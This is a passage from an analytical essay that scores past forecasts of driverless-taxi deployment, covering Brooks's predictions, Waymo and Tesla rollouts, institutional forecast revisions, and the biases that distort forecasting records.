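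| Driverless taxis on all streets in Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York | 2035 | No service in either |

This is a much better record than the executives', and Brooks made these forecasts when most of the industry expected driverless taxis within two or three years. (His 2020 copy of the table gives 2022 for the first forecast, although he says he has never altered the dates. The discrepancy doesn't affect the result.)

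The exception is the forecast for 2032. In January 2025 Brooks conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. He still declined to count it, because remote staff help the cars and Waymo is less flexible than a human driver about where it stops. He marks such cases as "hemming and hawing", a category he added for achievements that look like what he predicted but fall short of what companies had promised.

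His critics call this rules lawyering. In *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a Hacker News discussion that calvinfo started, the reader bhelkey argued that Brooks's original predictions were clear and that he had made them stricter when he judged them. Bhelkey cited Waymo's 2024 disengagement rate, about one every 10,000 miles, as evidence that its cars drive themselves. Another reader, who claimed to have worked on such systems, replied that disengagements don't include remote help, and that companies keep the frequency of that help secret. Bhelkey accepted the correction and proposed a test under which a car that needed help every 10 to 20 minutes would not count as Level 4.

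California's figures now make it possible to apply bhelkey's test. Waymo's cars there stopped for remote assistance about once every 200 miles in the summer of 2026. At an average of 15 miles an hour, that is once in more than 13 hours of driving. Brooks had written that help was believed to come "every few miles", which may have been true of Cruise, whose cars reportedly needed it about every five miles. The Californian count could omit advice given to moving cars, but it would have to omit nearly all of it for Waymo to fail the test.

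The wording also gives Brooks little support. His 2018 forecast did not mention remote staff. In 2019 he added that "driverless" ruled out a human "operating it remotely", which describes remote driving. Waymo's remote staff mostly give advice, and under the SAE standard that Brooks relies on, a vehicle can receive remote assistance and still count as driverless.

Brooks's complaint about stopping places is stronger, because his forecast did specify arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points. On two dozen Waymo rides in 2025, he found that the car chose where to collect him and rarely stopped right at his house. A strict judge could side with him for that reason. But most passengers would probably say that a taxi that takes them from near their door to almost any address in San Francisco is the service he said would not exist before 2032.

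Brooks also has fewer reasons now for refusing to count Waymo. In January 2020, he objected that its service was in Chandler, a suburb, that only approved riders could use it, that it stopped for rain, and that a remote human watched every ride. The first three objections no longer apply.

The forecast about 50 cities looks more likely to hold. In January 2026, Brooks noted that Waymo served five cities and had promised five more that year. He thought it had a good chance of opening them but was unlikely to then grow fivefold in 2027, which it would have to do to prove him wrong. Waymo expanded faster than it had promised, reaching ten markets in February, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*, and 14 by September, by Compton's count. Las Vegas became the 15th in October.

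Those 15 places contain more than 15 of the 100 biggest cities, because Waymo's Phoenix zone includes Mesa, Scottsdale and Chandler, and its San Francisco zone reaches San José. Tesla adds Fort Worth, bringing the total to about 20, up from nine at the start of the year. For Brooks to be wrong, another 30 would have to follow by the end of 2027, nearly three times as many as were added in 2026, so he will probably be right, though by a smaller margin than he expected. Some of the 20 are also barely covered. Waymo says its Las Vegas service area, for example, is 24 square miles.

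Brooks's forecast refers to "such" taxi services "as above", and the line above it describes cars that people also drive at other times. On a strict reading, neither Waymo's fleet nor Tesla's Cybercabs would count, which would make the forecast almost impossible to prove wrong.

Brooks's worst forecasts have been about Tesla. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla was not on a path to becoming a real service, and that taxis without a steering wheel were "years away from any realistic deployment". Cybercabs began carrying passengers in Austin that September, and by November Tesla had more driverless vehicles on the Texas register than Waymo. Brooks had followed Musk's broken promises for years, and although they were a good reason to discount Musk's later claims, he could not judge well from them what Tesla's engineers had achieved since.

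### How institutions revised their forecasts

Banks, consultancies and data firms have less at stake than carmakers do, and they revise their forecasts more openly. They have revised them toward both faster and slower deployment.

The forecasting business that is now S&P Global Mobility grew more optimistic as the carmakers did. In 2014, as IHS Automotive, it forecast worldwide sales of about 230,000 self-driving cars in 2025 and 11.8 million in 2035. Two years later it raised those forecasts to nearly 600,000 and 21 million. In 2018 it expected annual sales of 33 million by 2040. By 2023 it thought a car able to drive anywhere without human help was unlikely to be on public sale before 2035.

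We can roughly check the forecasts for 2025. Waymo had a little over 3,000 vehicles at the end of that year, and the largest Chinese fleets were of a similar size or smaller. Even if we count every robotaxi in the world as a 2025 sale, the lower forecast was too high by a factor of ten or more, and the 2016 revision had increased the error.

Boston Consulting Group (BCG) has also lowered its forecast. In 2015 it expected fully autonomous cars to make up about 10% of new car sales worldwide in 2035. In a 2025 report written with the World Economic Forum, it forecast that about 4% of new personal cars in 2035 would be Level 4. The earlier figure was not limited to personal cars, but the outlook for privately owned driverless cars had clearly worsened.

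The same report gave a more optimistic forecast for robotaxis, which it said would operate at large scale in 40 to 80 cities by 2035, most of them in China and the United States. Waymo's 15 areas would be a good start if every launch counted, but only a few places in the world qualify so far if "large scale" means a fleet like San Francisco's, with more than a thousand cars.

Goldman Sachs has moved the other way. In 2025 its researchers forecast about 35,000 American robotaxis in 2030, with revenue of $7 billion and around 8% of the ride-hailing market. Its more recent figure for the American robotaxi market in 2030 is $19 billion. At an assumed $20 a ride, the two forecasts work out as follows:

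- $7 billion ÷ $20 ÷ 52 = 6.7 million rides a week, or 7% of today's market
- $19 billion ÷ $20 ÷ 52 = 18.3 million rides a week, or 19% of today's market

The bank's forecast has therefore moved from about the level of the superforecasters on FRI's panel to about the level of the experts. Waymo and Tesla may now provide about 800,000 rides a week. From there, rides would have to grow about 80% a year to meet the old forecast and about 140% a year to meet the new one. The increase is surprising because Waymo's growth slowed during 2026. Tesla's expansion and Waymo's new funding may explain it, but neither has yet raised the national ride count as much as the new forecast requires.

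IHS raised its forecasts in the years when companies were announcing dates and cut them after those dates had passed, which suggests that it was following the industry's announcements more than any independent evidence. Revising a forecast is reasonable in itself, and a forecaster who never changed a 2016 estimate would deserve less trust.

### What distorts the record

Companies have good reasons to name an early date, because it can attract investors, engineers and customers, and any penalty for missing it comes later, if at all. Ehsan puts Tesla's market value at $1.68 trillion, about 196 times its expected 2027 earnings, and argues that this price already assumes Musk's timeline is right. When Musk and his executives spoke more cautiously in July 2026, Tesla's shares fell 9.8% during the day and the company lost more than $140 billion in value, according to Reuters. The fall shows how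 much money depends on driverless cars, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the cautious tone, because investors were also reacting to the slow rollout and the quarter's results.

Waymo also has a financial interest in its forecasts. Its co-chief executive predicted a million paid rides a week in the same month the company raised $16 billion.

A company that misses a forecast date faces little legal risk. Tesla's January 2025 earnings call, on which Musk promised the June launch in Austin, opened with a warning that actual results could "differ materially" from the company's predictions (Fortune, 2025). American law protects many forecasts that come with such warnings. In September 2024 a judge dismissed a suit by Tesla investors over Musk's statements about self-driving, accepting the company's argument that they were "corporate puffery", meaning optimism too vague for an investor to rely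 on. The judge allowed the investors to file a revised complaint.

Press coverage then makes bold forecasts sound more certain. Gambrell and Condon write that Musk "expects" hundreds of thousands of self-driving Teslas on the road, but the headline uses "vows". He qualified his forecast that the service would reach half the population even more, saying "probably" twice and calling it a goal, subject to regulatory approval. A year later Reuters summarised it as a statement that the service would be available to half the country. That summary is fair as journalism, and Musk knows how such remarks will be reported. The forecast was wrong even with its qualifications, but someone scoring it should treat it as perhaps a 60% forecast instead of a certainty.

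People who compile failed predictions add another bias. Almost every entry in Electrek's list of Musk's claims since 2015 is a failure. The list leaves out the Tesla that drove itself to its buyer in June 2025 and the start of Cybercab production in April 2026, which he had announced that January. These were small achievements that Tesla largely controlled, so including them would not make his record good. But a reader who saw only the failures would conclude that none of his dates can be believed, even though his near-term production dates have been more reliable than his dates for what the software would do.

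Launch dates given without probabilities can mislead people even when everyone involved is honest. An engineer may tell the chief executive that a launch has an even chance of happening by December, and the press release may then give December as the date. If every company did this, half of all launches would miss their dates, and outsiders would call the industry dishonest even though its private estimates were calibrated. Few companies publish those estimates, so outsiders can't tell how much of the error in announced dates comes from what companies believed and how much from how they publicized it.

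Sceptics benefit from a different asymmetry. A forecast of "no earlier than 2028" is wrong only if the event happens before 2028, and it stays right even if the event never happens. A forecaster who wrote "no earlier than 2050" beside every entry in Brooks's table would have a nearly perfect record so far, but would have given readers almost no information.

In 2020 Brooks wrote that he might eventually use a separate colour for predicted events that still had not happened years after the date he gave, to show that he had been too optimistic. He has applied the same idea to his prediction that electric cars would not reach 30% of American sales before 2027. That prediction will almost certainly prove correct, because their share was only 10.5% in the third quarter of 2025, even though buyers were rushing to use a tax credit that ended on 30 September. He still calls himself "way too optimistic",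 because he had thought 30% was possible soon after the start of 2027.

Adding a "by" date removes most of the problem. Brooks's forecast that a major city will ban human drivers from a sizeable area between 2027 and 2031 can prove too early or too late, and it is the riskiest entry in his table. Probabilities would also help. If "no earlier than 2032" had meant a 10% chance of an earlier arrival, Waymo's service would have given him a Brier score of 0.81 on that question, and he would have had less reason to argue about whether the service counted.

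### Whether errors shrank after 2020

Waymo's forecasts have become much more accurate. Its 2018 plan implied a million trips a day by about 2022, and in late 2026 it provides 7% to 10% of that. Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) set a target of a million trips a week by the end of 2026, and the company has reached 50% to 70% of it.

Waymo's launch dates have been even more reliable. It promised to open in Austin and Atlanta in 2025 and did. In November 2025, its *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) listed Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando for 2026, and all five had riders by the end of February. Waymo admitted riders gradually, and in San Antonio it was 14 October before anyone could download the app and book a ride, but that was still within the year. Waymo had also announced Washington for 2026, but the date there depended on a change in the law, and the city was not among the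 15 places Waymo served at the end of October.

These forecasts were much easier than the old ones. Waymo began driverless operation in Miami the day it made the announcement, and planned to start in the other four cities within weeks. In 2016, Ford was forecasting five years ahead about a car it had not yet built. A fair comparison would need forecasts with the same lead time, and there are few recent ones. One is Barra's January 2022 statement about a General Motors driverless car for private buyers. That forecast failed as badly as any from 2016, and in October 2025 the company was promising only a system that would let drivers take their eyes off the road, due in 2028.

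Tesla has become better at forecasting when it will launch a service, but not how many cars it will deploy. The driverless service Musk promised for June 2025 began about seven months late, whereas his 2015 promise of complete autonomy is now nine years overdue. He also forecast "hundreds of thousands" of self-driving cars by the end of 2026, which must mean at least 200,000. The Texas register held less than 1% of that number in November. A company can launch a few dozen cars with some problems still unsolved, but it has to solve them before it can deploy 200,000.

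Forecasts appear more accurate now than in 2016 partly because the companies that were most wrong have dropped out. Ford, Lyft, Uber and General Motors made some of the worst forecasts of the 2010s, and all four have since closed, sold or stopped funding the units that were supposed to fulfil them. They no longer announce dates for driverless taxi fleets of their own. Much of the record now comes from Waymo, which survived partly because its technology was better.

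Waymo has also become more careful about timelines where it lacks permission to operate. Waymo (2025) said that it "intend[ed]" to offer driverless rides in London in 2026 and would work with national leaders to get the necessary approval. Waymo describes 2028 as a goal for Toronto. Both statements are more modest than the promises of 2016, and either would help the company explain a delay.

The deadlines for the boldest long-range forecasts made since 2020 have not yet passed. In May 2026 Musk predicted that most miles would be autonomous within five to ten years, and Electrek agreed with him after listing a decade of his broken promises. Autonomous miles are now about 0.012% of miles driven in the United States, so their share would have to double 12 times to reach half. It would have to double every five months to get there by 2031, or every ten months to get there by 2036. Waymo's mileage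 has been doubling about every ten months.
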